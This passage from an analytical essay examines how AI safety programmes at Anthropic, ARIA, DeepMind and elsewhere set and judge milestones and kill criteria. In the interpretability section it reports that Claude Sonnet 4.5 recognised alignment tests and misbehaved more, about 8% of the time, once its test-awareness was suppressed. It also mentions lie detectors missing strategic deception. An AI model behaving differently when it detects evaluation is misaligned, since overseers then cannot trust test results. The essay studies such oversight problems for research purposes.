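The last goal has the best test, with a real baseline and a clear threshold. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and it promised an internal system that would match or exceed what all of them found together. On 8 questions and 3 versions of the safeguards, the system beat the best outside entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. The comparison uses only the best outside entry for each combination, so it does not show whether the outsiders collectively found a wider variety of methods.

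Anthropic grades all of this itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review of the company's Risk Reports, but not of the Roadmap. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, see the unredacted Roadmap, so people inside the company could object to a generous grade.

The most important goal for alignment research is the one Anthropic retired. It included regular audits of whether Anthropic's models behave as the company wants, as described in Claude's Constitution. The audits were to use interpretability in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". No past or current goal in the Roadmap repeats Amodei's 2027 goal, but this one came closest. It also set the right baseline, since interpretability had to add to what Anthropic could learn from watching the model. Anthropic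 had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part.

When the goal expired, Anthropic reported that interpretability was now an important part of its audits and that evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. This shows that Anthropic uses interpretability, but not whether auditors learned anything they would otherwise have missed, which was the point of the original wording. Anthropic admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

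Anthropic had also checked samples of its training data against the Constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found no problems that existing reviews had missed. Dropping a method that adds nothing to the baseline is good practice. But a check may find nothing because the data is clean or because the check fails to detect problems, and Anthropic could have distinguished the two by adding some bad examples to the sample.

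Anthropic explained the retirement by saying it wanted to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. It had promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it could not carry it out, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did so here. The Roadmap now has dated goals for security, policy, investigating misuse and monitoring Anthropic's own AI development, but none for alignment beyond a promise to keep the published Constitution up to date. It still lists consistent alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to have in place when AI can automate the work of large research teams, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

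### Dates with and without consequences

Two of the Roadmap's goals committed Anthropic to making a decision soon after the deadline, and it made both decisions. The data report was three days early, and Anthropic decided within the promised six weeks not to set another goal. It postponed the first phase of the security trial by four and a half months to work on something else, and said at the time that it doubted whether isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. It also warned that it might drop the project after that phase. Instead, it began putting the controls into use and now plans to run some systems in isolated environments soon. Finishing the phase seems to have changed the company's mind, or at least preceded the change, although the phase left out the physical security included in the original goal.

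By contrast, OpenAI's four-year goal no longer has a team, and Anthropic's alignment goal ended without a successor. The comparison is weak evidence that stating a consequence makes the difference, because writing a report or an inventory is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, and Anthropic reached its goal on automated attacks early with no stated consequence. The decisions also required little of Anthropic, which had promised only to make them.

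Anthropic has some experience with a more serious consequence. Under earlier versions of its policy, it could not release a model above a certain level of capability without stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. The company activated those safeguards in May 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counts them among the policy's successes. This is evidence that blocking a release gets engineers to finish a task they broadly know how to do. It is much weaker evidence about research, which may fail however hard people try. In research, a consequence is useful for settling beforehand what the company will do if it doesn't get the result.

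Amodei came close to stating a consequence for missing his own goal. He wrote that he was very concerned about deploying a "country of geniuses" without a better grasp of interpretability, and that he found it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work. He suggested that if export controls kept the United States ahead of China, it might spend part of its lead on getting interpretability ready first. He did not say that Anthropic would hold back a model if interpretability could not detect most of its problems by 2027.

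## Stage decisions in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own goals and decide for themselves whether they have met them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, divided much of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme into stages and planned a review before releasing more money. In late 2025 it cancelled the programme's largest award before choosing a recipient, because AI was advancing faster than the programme's director had expected.

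### Proof in place of testing

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan he wrote as the programme's first director, began with a weakness of ordinary safety testing. Testers can put only a finite number of questions to a model, so finding no problem tells them little about the questions they didn't ask. He wanted a guarantee for a whole family of situations:

for every starting condition C in the family I: P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

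In the Safeguarded AI approach, people and AI systems first write a mathematical model of the AI's environment, such as a power grid and the range of demand it may face. They then write a safety specification in the model's terms. One of Dalrymple's examples allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A powerful AI trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small program checks the proof. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

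The approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding out that 8,051 is not prime takes some searching, but anyone who has the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, people don't have to trust the AI that found a proof, only the checker, which is simple enough for them to verify.

A proof of this kind depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model of the grid leaves out a type of storm, the guarantee doesn't cover that storm. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit the models and wanted software to watch for readings that don't fit them. A simpler backup controller could take over whenever a check failed.

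He divided the programme into three technical areas and gave each a sceptical claim to disprove.

| Area | Claim to disprove | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | Training AI to meet such a specification provably would not be competitive | A simulated controller with proven safety bounds that performs better than uncertified ones and copes better with adverse events |
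| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation that keeps one in everyday operation |

By the end of the programme, ARIA hoped to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. This milestone is ambitious, and existing operations give it a real baseline. Dalrymple wrote that success in any one area would make the programme valuable and that success in all three would show a viable path to safe, transformative AI. He named no result that would count against the approach.

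Dalrymple's largest aim was to change what people expected of the gatekeeper route. He argued that rival developers would have reason to agree to follow it if people came to believe it would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. In a later edition of the plan, he estimated that people expected about 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would move those expectations to about 13 years and 6%. ARIA could have cheaply tested whether expectations moved by surveying the same experts at the start and end of the programme.

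### A review before the money

A stage decision is a funder's choice, at a set point, about whether to release the next part of a budget. MIRI, Timaeus and the Google DeepMind team all reviewed their own agendas, whereas in a stage decision someone outside the team judges the work on a known date. A team that fails gets no more money. Unlike a team that already has its money, a team facing a stage decision stops by default, because the funder has to release more money for the work to continue.

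The funder still has to choose a threshold. ARIA's August 2024 call for pilot projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), listed what the agency would assess, and later calls did the same for other parts of the programme. The call for teams to build the software and its interfaces, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), included a "go/no-go" decision after a year.

| Part | First stage | What ARIA would assess | Next stage |
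|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | £5.4 million for about ten pilots, until March 2026 | Understanding of customers, access to data, tests for evaluating a system, a credible route to deployment | About £8 million for two to four teams |
| Software and interfaces | The first 12 months of a £14.2 million budget for three to six teams | Software: how well teams defined the requirements. Interfaces: a small set designed and tested | A further 15 to 18 months |
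| Machine learning | £1 million for up to five teams to write proposals | Technical plan, staff, governance, security and outside funding | £18 million for one organisation |

Apart from a minimum for outside funding, none of these assessments had a numerical threshold. The software teams, for example, had to show they could work out what the programme needed from them. Nearly every competent team should manage that, so it was a sensible kill criterion for a project but did not test the agenda.

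The theorists who were to design the mathematical language faced a looser standard. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) lists up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 awards in the theorists' first year. Dalrymple intended to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review, which would show whether they were cooperating but not whether the idea was sound.

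ARIA's best safeguard was to have parts of the programme judge one another. The applications teams would build the benchmarks for the machine learning organisation, which would approve the software teams' requirements. Each would have a reason to be strict because it would have to use the work it judged.

The agency also expected to adjust milestones during projects. Software teams would propose quarterly milestones and revise them with ARIA, which could then continue, redirect or end a project. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) studies a similar practice at ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research. Revising a milestone is sensible when early results show that it was pointless, but it makes the record harder to interpret. If a director replaces every milestone that a team is about to miss, the team will never miss one. Keeping the old wording next to the new,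 as Anthropic does with its Roadmap, would let outsiders see when this happens.

### The £18 million award

The machine learning award came to about 30% of the programme. ARIA wanted a single UK non-profit organisation to develop the AI that would help write the models, find the proofs and train the controllers. In April 2025 ARIA warned that its bar was high and that it might fund no one if it was not confident enough in any team.

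In June ARIA asked applicants to propose a metric for each of four technical objectives and to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it. Applicants also had to forecast how each metric would change over two years, allowing both for their own work and for general progress in AI. Research funders rarely ask for this forecast, but it matters because a team can hit its target even if the award adds little. Suppose off-the-shelf tools can prove 30 of 100 safety claims today, and a team expects to reach 80 by the end of 2027. If general progress would bring off-the-shelf tools to 40 by then, the award adds 40 proofs. If it would bring them to 75, the award adds five. ARIA did not say how small the difference would have to be for it to withhold funding.

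Applications were due on 1 October 2025. On 28 November ARIA published *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple explaining that the agency had stopped the selection. He said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supported this. He now expected that many of the capabilities the award was meant to produce would arrive soon without it.

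The decision came out of a conversation in which Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, as did the chief executive. Dalrymple admitted it had not occurred to him that they could abandon the process so late.

ARIA changed the plan because AI had progressed faster than expected, and no condition written beforehand triggered the change. ARIA had reserved the right to fund nobody, but only if the applicants were not convincing. The reason it gave in November was that the work had become less valuable, regardless of who did it. Dalrymple's expectations about AI served as an informal baseline, but the interview does not include them, so outsiders can't tell how far the models had exceeded them. It also doesn't mention the applicants' own forecasts, which would have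 been the most relevant evidence.

Dalrymple stopped this work because he expected its results to arrive in time anyway, whereas Soares had wound down MIRI's private programme partly because it was unlikely to finish in time. Dalrymple's argument is reasonable for writing models and finding proofs, which general-purpose AI systems are getting better at. It is less convincing for training controllers that are easy to verify, since AI companies have less reason to work on that. ARIA never tested whether a proven controller could beat uncertified ones, so the sceptical claim about machine learning is as unresolved as it was in 2024.

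Staging limited what the change cost ARIA, which had budgeted £1 million for proposals and had not yet committed the £18 million. The change was harder on applicants, because ARIA had asked them for proposals of up to 50 pages and evidence of at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere. If a funder did this often, fewer serious teams would soon be willing to apply.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

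Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, became its director in 2026, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Ammann's revised plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves the £18 million into the scaffolding, now called tooling. ARIA first designed these tools mainly for AI that controls physical systems, but they are now also meant to help AI agents verify software, computer hardware and scientific models.

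Ammann also gives a second, more fundamental reason for the change. She considers it less likely that countries and companies will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. In November 2025 ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, but six months later it had given up the original plan's main route to reducing the risk from advanced AI.

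ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that fast progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Under the original plan, developers would keep the most powerful systems contained and use them to produce narrower, proven applications. If anyone can use the powerful systems directly, a safer alternative protects people much less. This is the closest ARIA comes to reporting a failed test, but it gives no measure or date for judging the hypothesis.

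The pilots could therefore no longer advance to the second phase. One team, working on drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes, which is much of what ARIA had asked for. ARIA let the pilots run to their planned end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, through software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. In 2024 ARIA had left verified software out of the programme because AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had demonstrated both in a project whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that work, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple justified the change by pointing out that software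 gives faster feedback than power grids and that AI is putting sophisticated cyberattacks within more people's reach. Ammann adds that proofs have usually taken far more work as systems grow, so verifying large ones with AI would be new. These are good reasons to do the work, though success would provide little evidence about whether AI can safely run a power grid.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It reviews applications for further projects in quarterly batches and may make no awards in a given round. Teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group will attack each verified system. Such attacks are a better test than any in the 2024 and 2025 stages, because they can expose problems that the program checking the proof would miss, such as a false assumption about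 how the software will run.

The cancelled machine learning organisation was also supposed to approve the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and take over their code in 2027. Ammann lists care of the code after the programme as an open question, but does not say who now approves the requirements. If the software projects started on schedule, their go/no-go decision was due around June 2026. The programme page lists no outcome.

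The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points" on systems that matter, plus the tools that make them possible, but gives no numerical target for either. She plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves. The cancelled award showed that some revision is unavoidable, but ARIA could still set a fixed standard for each group of projects before they begin, for example by specifying the size of the system a team must verify.

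Ammann also assumes that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", and this assumption could become a kill criterion for the whole approach. People can use AI agents to help with proofs without trusting them blindly, but how much the agents help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She intends to monitor whether alignment methods keep working as models improve and whether the assumption is still reasonable. She does not say what evidence would lead her to drop it, or what ARIA would do then.

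## The objection that criteria are premature for exploratory research

Few of the research leaders described so far, Ammann among them, said what evidence would make them give up their approach. Perhaps nobody could have answered that question well, because exploratory research starts before a field agrees on its concepts, problems or tests, though some may also have been avoiding it. On this view, a criterion written that early is likely to be bad, and following it may do more harm than having none.

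### Four ways a criterion can come too early

A team needs the right concepts before it can choose the right measure. In 1750 many chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. A chemist who wanted a strict, checkable milestone could have promised to isolate phlogiston and weigh it within five years. But phlogiston does not exist, and working toward that milestone would have led the chemist away from the real discovery that burning takes up oxygen.

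Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, has described his own field as at this kind of early stage. In a 2020 essay, *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers did not agree on what they were studying or how to evaluate the results. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah wrote that his team was still laying foundations, mainly by working on superposition, which had often obscured its longer-term path.

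Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows what can happen when researchers adopt a measure before they know how to interpret it. The team spent much of 2024 reducing the error in SAEs' reconstructions of a model's activations. It admitted in its December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it did not know what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how low the error had to be. A milestone such as "halve the error by June" would have been precise but nearly useless.

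Even with a good measure, missing a milestone is weak evidence against an agenda that is bound to be slow. Suppose 30% of sound agendas reach a milestone by its date, and 5% of unsound ones do. If a funder starts out 50% confident that an agenda is sound, then by Bayes' rule reaching the milestone raises that to 86%, but missing it lowers it only to 42%. A funder who closed every agenda that missed would close 70 of every 100 sound ones. With a later date, a miss would be stronger evidence. If 80% of sound agendas and 15% of unsound ones reached the milestone within ten years, a miss would lower the funder's confidence to 19%. But choosing that date requires knowing how long sound agendas take, and in a new field too few have succeeded for anyone to know.

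Milestones also draw people towards work that is easy to measure. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning. It could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. A team with a deadline has good reason to build that detector, so the harder problem gets less attention than it would without the milestone.

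The last worry is that early stopping kills ideas that pay off late. In 1815 William Prout, an English doctor, proposed that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so their weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight came out at about 35.5, and more careful weighing did not bring it to a whole number. About a century later, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights of 35 and 37, in a ratio of roughly three to one, which gives an average of 35.5. Any reasonable kill criterion would have ended Prout's programme well before that discovery.

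Prout's case is also unusually lucky. People remember it because he turned out to be largely right, and nobody has listed the ideas that nineteenth-century chemists kept pursuing for decades without success. A few famous late successes show that patience sometimes works, but they don't show how often, which a funder needs to know before deciding whether to wait.

### Lakatos and Feyerabend on when to stop

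The philosopher Imre Lakatos used Prout's programme as an example in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He held that scientists protect the core ideas of a programme by adjusting the assumptions around them, and that this is normal. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments produced new predictions and some of those came true, and degenerating if they only explained away each failure after it happened.

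Lakatos's standard gives a way to judge a shifted goal without forbidding it. When Timaeus found that its "transitions" could be slow, it began calling them "developmental stages". By that standard, the change was healthy if the looser idea led to a surprising prediction that turned out to be true, and a bad sign if it only removed the mismatch between the old term and the evidence.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, replied that the standard could never require anyone to abandon a programme. A degenerating programme may recover, as Prout's did, so its supporters can always ask for a little more time. The standard would have force only with a time limit, and any particular limit would be arbitrary.

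Lakatos accepted much of this. He wrote that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they don't deny its poor record, but that journals may then refuse the papers and foundations may refuse the money. Feyerabend thought this left scientists with no rule at all. But it does allow that a researcher can reasonably persist while a funder reasonably stops paying, two decisions that the objection tends to treat as one. Feyerabend's point also supports setting dates for decisions. If no amount of evidence will ever force a decision, someone has to choose when to make it, and the best time to choose is before anyone has a bad result to defend.

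### What tolerance for failure buys

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models the harm that early stopping can do. In the model, a worker can shirk, use a known method or try an unproven one, and an employer chooses how to pay. The best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A researcher has two years. The known method succeeds half the time in each year. A new method has a 35% chance of succeeding in both years and a 65% chance of succeeding in neither. A researcher who tries the new method first can switch to the known one if the first year fails. The table gives the expected number of successful years.

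| Funding rule | Known method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Money for both years, whatever happens | 1.0 | 1.025 |
| Money stops after a failed first year | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Trying the new method is slightly better under the first rule but worse under the second, so a sensible researcher under the second rule chooses the safer option. The stopping rule changes what people choose to work on even before it ends any project. The funder may never notice, because the proposals it receives all look solid.

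But the researcher in this example does drop the new method after one bad year. The funder tolerates the researcher's failure but does not pay for a second year of the failed idea. Manso also found that both job security and timely feedback on performance are essential. The model therefore supports strict tests of methods if the researchers whose methods fail keep their jobs. It gives much less support for allowing a team more time on the same idea.

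Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which subjects ran a simulated lemonade stand. Subjects who were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success explored more, and were more likely to find a better business strategy, than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The threat of being fired reduced innovation. These results may not carry over to alignment research, where there may be no better strategy to find and testing one may take much longer than the few minutes it took in the experiment.

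The best evidence from real science concerns two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity, backs individual scientists, gives them freedom to change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, pays for projects with short review cycles and deliverables set in advance, and rarely forgives failure at renewal. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, tracking them through 2006, and compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.

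HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison would have overstated the programme's effect. The researchers gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled HHMI's choices, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date. They estimated that the HHMI programme raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI's scientists also moved into new areas more often, and published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. These less-cited papers suggest that the scientists were taking bigger risks, and were not merely rising stars whom HHMI had spotted early.

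The study cannot show that tolerance caused the gains. HHMI may have seen promise that publication records don't show, and its scientists also got generous money, prestige and freedom. HHMI also reviews its scientists after about five years, ends some appointments, and gives those who lose theirs time to wind down. The study therefore compares a later, more lenient review with an earlier, stricter one, and offers no evidence about work that is never reviewed.

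### The dispute among interpretability researchers

Interpretability researchers have had this argument in public since late 2025. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had cut back its SAE research earlier that year, published a post that asked researchers to choose a "North Star" (a stepping stone towards safe advanced AI) and a proxy task that measures progress towards it. The team had given up on complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its own main goal, though it said that others should keep trying.

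In one of its examples, Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened the internal pattern associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team did not need to understand the whole model to repair the test.

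The post leaves room for curiosity. In an exploratory project, a researcher starts in a promising setting, follows whatever looks interesting for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then has to find a task that confirms the insight. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change to the model. If the period ends without results, the researcher may extend it once, for another fixed period, and otherwise moves on.

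For instance, two researchers whom the team supervised compared a model trained to reason with the ordinary model it came from. They found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. They guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. No one could have specified that test at the start of the project, because it depended on a pattern nobody had yet noticed.

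Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared full understanding to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers watch a program run step by step. Programmers without one add print statements and guess from the partial output. Gao also argued that understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems. Someone who knows why a safety method works has some chance of seeing when it will stop working.

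Gao did not ask to be excused from measurement. He claimed that ambitious work has good feedback of its own, and gave two kinds:

- **Feature quality:** researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use the explanation to simulate the feature's activity, and put the simulated values into the model. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.
- **Circuit faithfulness:** researchers identify the small part of a network, or circuit, that they think produces a behaviour, and disrupt everything else. If they are right, the behaviour should survive.

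He could point to progress on this second measure. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and checks its explanations against a somewhat stricter standard. But it finds these circuits in new models trained to be simple, which Gao admits makes the comparison harder.

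The weak point is at the top of the scale. Gao wrote that the strongest measures he and others can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The DeepMind test of SAEs had the reverse problem, a baseline so good that nothing could beat it. Neither kind of test can separate sound agendas from unsound ones. Gao reasonably proposes moving to stricter measures as the field improves, but he set no dates and named no step that would count against the whole effort if researchers failed to reach it.

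An opponent in the discussion questioned his goal. Full human understanding of a large model looks impossible, because no person can hold everything it has learned. If the goal is to answer any particular question about the model, the person still has to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in it makes the answer wrong. And if a good but fallible answer is enough, it is hard to see how ambitious work differs from pragmatic work. The same critic liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue, so the two sides disagreed less about what to fund than about what to call it.

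Google DeepMind and Gao do disagree about which measures should count. DeepMind wants to judge reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks, and says that a confirming test should not rest purely on interpretability's own concepts. Gao accepts measures that are internal to the field. Experience with SAEs favours DeepMind, since reconstruction error was an internal measure and the team learned little from improving it. But Gao's measures are more demanding than reconstruction error because they test whether an explanation is right, so a method that did well on them would have shown something real about the model.

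### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, made a broader complaint about the DeepMind post. He doubted that anyone can work out in advance how a major breakthrough will help. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them, and that considering only plans that would pay off within ten years would have made it even harder. Rohin Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. Ngo later agreed that he had been unclear and said he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

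Ngo's examples support only part of his case. Newton could not have said what mechanics would be good for, but he could say what it predicted about the planets, and astronomers could check. DeepMind asks for both a payoff and a test, and Ngo's objection is strong against requiring a payoff but weak against requiring a test.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, thinks that AI gives people a chance to ask what thinking is, and that they should take it whether or not the answers are useful. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares this chance to Galileo's. In 1609, Galileo improved the Dutch spyglass and showed Venice's senators ships far out at sea, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where he had nothing to gain, and found the moons of Jupiter.

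A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been working on the great questions of his time. Bau agreed, and edited the post to explain Galileo's interest in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected example is compatible with kill criteria, because Galileo would have passed a two-week time-box. He had a question and a new instrument that could help answer it, and he got an answer within about a week by watching the moons change places from night to night. Bau's main argument is also about science for its own sake, which is a good reason to fund research but not a reason to expect that it will make AI safe.

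The debate has continued in 2026 without a decisive result. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, endorses the change but warns that the harder a team optimises a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift from the real goal. Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, published in May, is more critical and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. The tests of planted behaviours in which unusual prompts beat interpretability tools support DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. Ambitious work has also continued. ARC released its tiny unexplained networks in January, and the organisers of a workshop on applying statistical physics to interpretability reported on it in June.

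One reader of Gao's post suggested a sequence of goals that could be more informative. He wanted to start a laboratory that would fully understand models with one layer, then two, then four. These goals are close to milestones, because a group that could not understand a one-layer model after several years of serious work would have reason to doubt that it could understand one with a hundred layers.

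### Which kind of research is it?

How much the objection matters depends on how people can judge the work. The philosopher Carlsmith sorts research this way in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* In "number-go-up" work, people ask whether a precise measure improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a theory fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual research, they have no experiments or proofs to rely on, so they have to judge the work by thinking and arguing. The last column below adds what a team could reasonably fix in advance.

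| Kind of research | Example in alignment | What a team can fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks | A threshold, a baseline and a date |
| Normal science | Testing whether auditors can find a planted objective | A question, a prediction and a time-box |
| Conceptual research | ARC's paper on eliciting latent knowledge | A review date, the judges and a spending limit |

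The categories depend on how people can evaluate research, not on how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because people could check the mathematics and the predictions. He does include Garrabrant's work on logical uncertainty, MIRI's best result. Anyone with the training can check Garrabrant's proofs, but they cannot check in the same way whether he formalised the right idea, which was much of what MIRI and its outside reviewers disagreed about.

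Conceptual research can also become experimental. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now run experiments on deceptive AI and on methods for supervising stronger systems, both of which began as theory. A team with a conceptual agenda could make this shift a milestone by stating which of its claims it expects to become testable, and by when. If none had after five years, the claims could still be true, but there would be good reason to review the team's work.

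The objection has little force for work that aims to improve a metric, apart from the worry about drift, and a team doing such work probably has no good excuse for refusing to name a threshold. Most interpretability is normal science, where researchers can usually name the question beforehand even though they often cannot name the result. The objection is strongest for conceptual research, though several replies are meant to keep some discipline even there.

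### Time-boxes and how fast good ideas show themselves

A time-box sets an end date without specifying a required result, which addresses the objection that nobody yet knows what to measure. Whether it also addresses the objection that some ideas need a long time to develop depends on how soon good ideas show promise.

Suppose one idea in ten is good and a researcher has 24 weeks, enough to try twelve ideas for two weeks each or three ideas for eight weeks each. If a good idea has a 50% chance of showing promise within two weeks and a 90% chance within eight, the researcher finds 0.6 good ideas on average with the short trials and 0.27 with the long ones. If the two-week chance is only 10%, the researcher finds 0.12 with the short trials, fewer than with the long ones. The two plans find the same number on average when the two-week chance is about 22%.

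Experiments on language models often take hours, so two weeks may be plenty. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments run at the speed of computers and give researchers unusually good access to what they study. But a theorist might need two weeks just to understand the problem. Google DeepMind recommends a longer period where feedback is slower, as in designing new kinds of neural network.

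The post also contains a counterexample. Lindsey prefers to explore freely and uses objective tasks as a check at the end. One project he supervised began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the team worked for a month or two without a clear goal. They then found a pattern inside the model that seemed to correspond to the character, and could test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended the project somewhere near the middle. DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team is likely to find something because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. That is plausible, but most researchers believe they have good judgement, so they may not be able to tell whether the same exception applies to them.

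A researcher who chooses the test after having the insight can pick from many possible tasks and will probably find one that works, which is part of the problem that pre-commitment is meant to prevent. DeepMind suggests talking to someone outside the project when the time runs out. A stricter version would have that person choose the final prediction, or at least write it down before anyone runs the experiment.

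### Criteria for learning

A team that cannot promise its method will work may still be able to commit to testing it by a set date. Google DeepMind wrote that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper made SAEs popular, it did not learn much either way about whether SAEs could give a readable picture of a model's activations. In hindsight, a helpful criterion would have been to compare SAEs with a simple classifier, on a task that someone else cares about, by the summer of 2024. This criterion would not have required SAEs to win, and it would probably have led to the discouraging comparison most of a year earlier.

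A milestone that requires an answer by a set date, whether positive or negative, handles slow agendas better than a success criterion does, because a sound agenda and an unsound one can both meet it. A team that misses it has spent its money without learning what it set out to learn, which is a reason to change the plan whether or not the agenda is sound.

Learning goals can be too vague, since almost any team can say after six months that it has learned a lot. Christiano's milestone for the end of 2022 had this fault. A usable learning goal includes the question, two or more possible answers, and what the team would do after each. DeepMind advises asking whether success on a task would really change your mind. The same question applies to failure, and if neither result would change your mind, the experiment isn't worth running.

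Conceptual research can sometimes meet this standard. Matolcsi met it in his criticism of ARC by naming the result on tiny networks that would surprise him. But a question such as whether "agency" is the right concept for thinking about advanced AI may have no point at which it gets answered. In that case, a learning criterion fails for the same reason as a success criterion.

### Reviews that can end in a decision

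In the slow-agenda example, there was still a 42% chance that the agenda was sound after a missed milestone. Closing it automatically would be foolish, but doing nothing would waste the information, so the sensible response is a review. DeepMind lets people treat its two-week period as a check-in. Researchers may continue if they have ideas or see progress, as long as they do so deliberately.

Feyerabend's reply applies to every such review, since a team can always argue for a little more time. One miss is weak evidence, but counting misses helps. Suppose the 30% and 5% are the chances of reaching the milestone in any one year, whatever happened before. Two misses in a row then lower the estimate to 35%, three to 29% and five to 18%. A team could agree at the start that one miss means a review, and that a third in a row means cutting the staff by half unless someone outside the team argues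 successfully against it.

MIRI's late advance in Vingean reflection shows why a single bad stretch should not be enough to end an agenda, and its repeated misses in error tolerance show why the number of misses matters. The experiments on failing products suggest bringing in someone new to do the review.

A review suits conceptual research better than any of the other replies, because experienced readers can often tell serious work from confused work even when they disagree about the conclusion. Carlsmith makes this point about philosophy, where people share some standards for a good argument but agree on few answers, though he still thinks humanity's record of judging such work is fairly poor. Reviewers can tell when a team has stopped producing anything interesting, but they may not notice when its interesting work is on the wrong problem.

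### Spreading the effort

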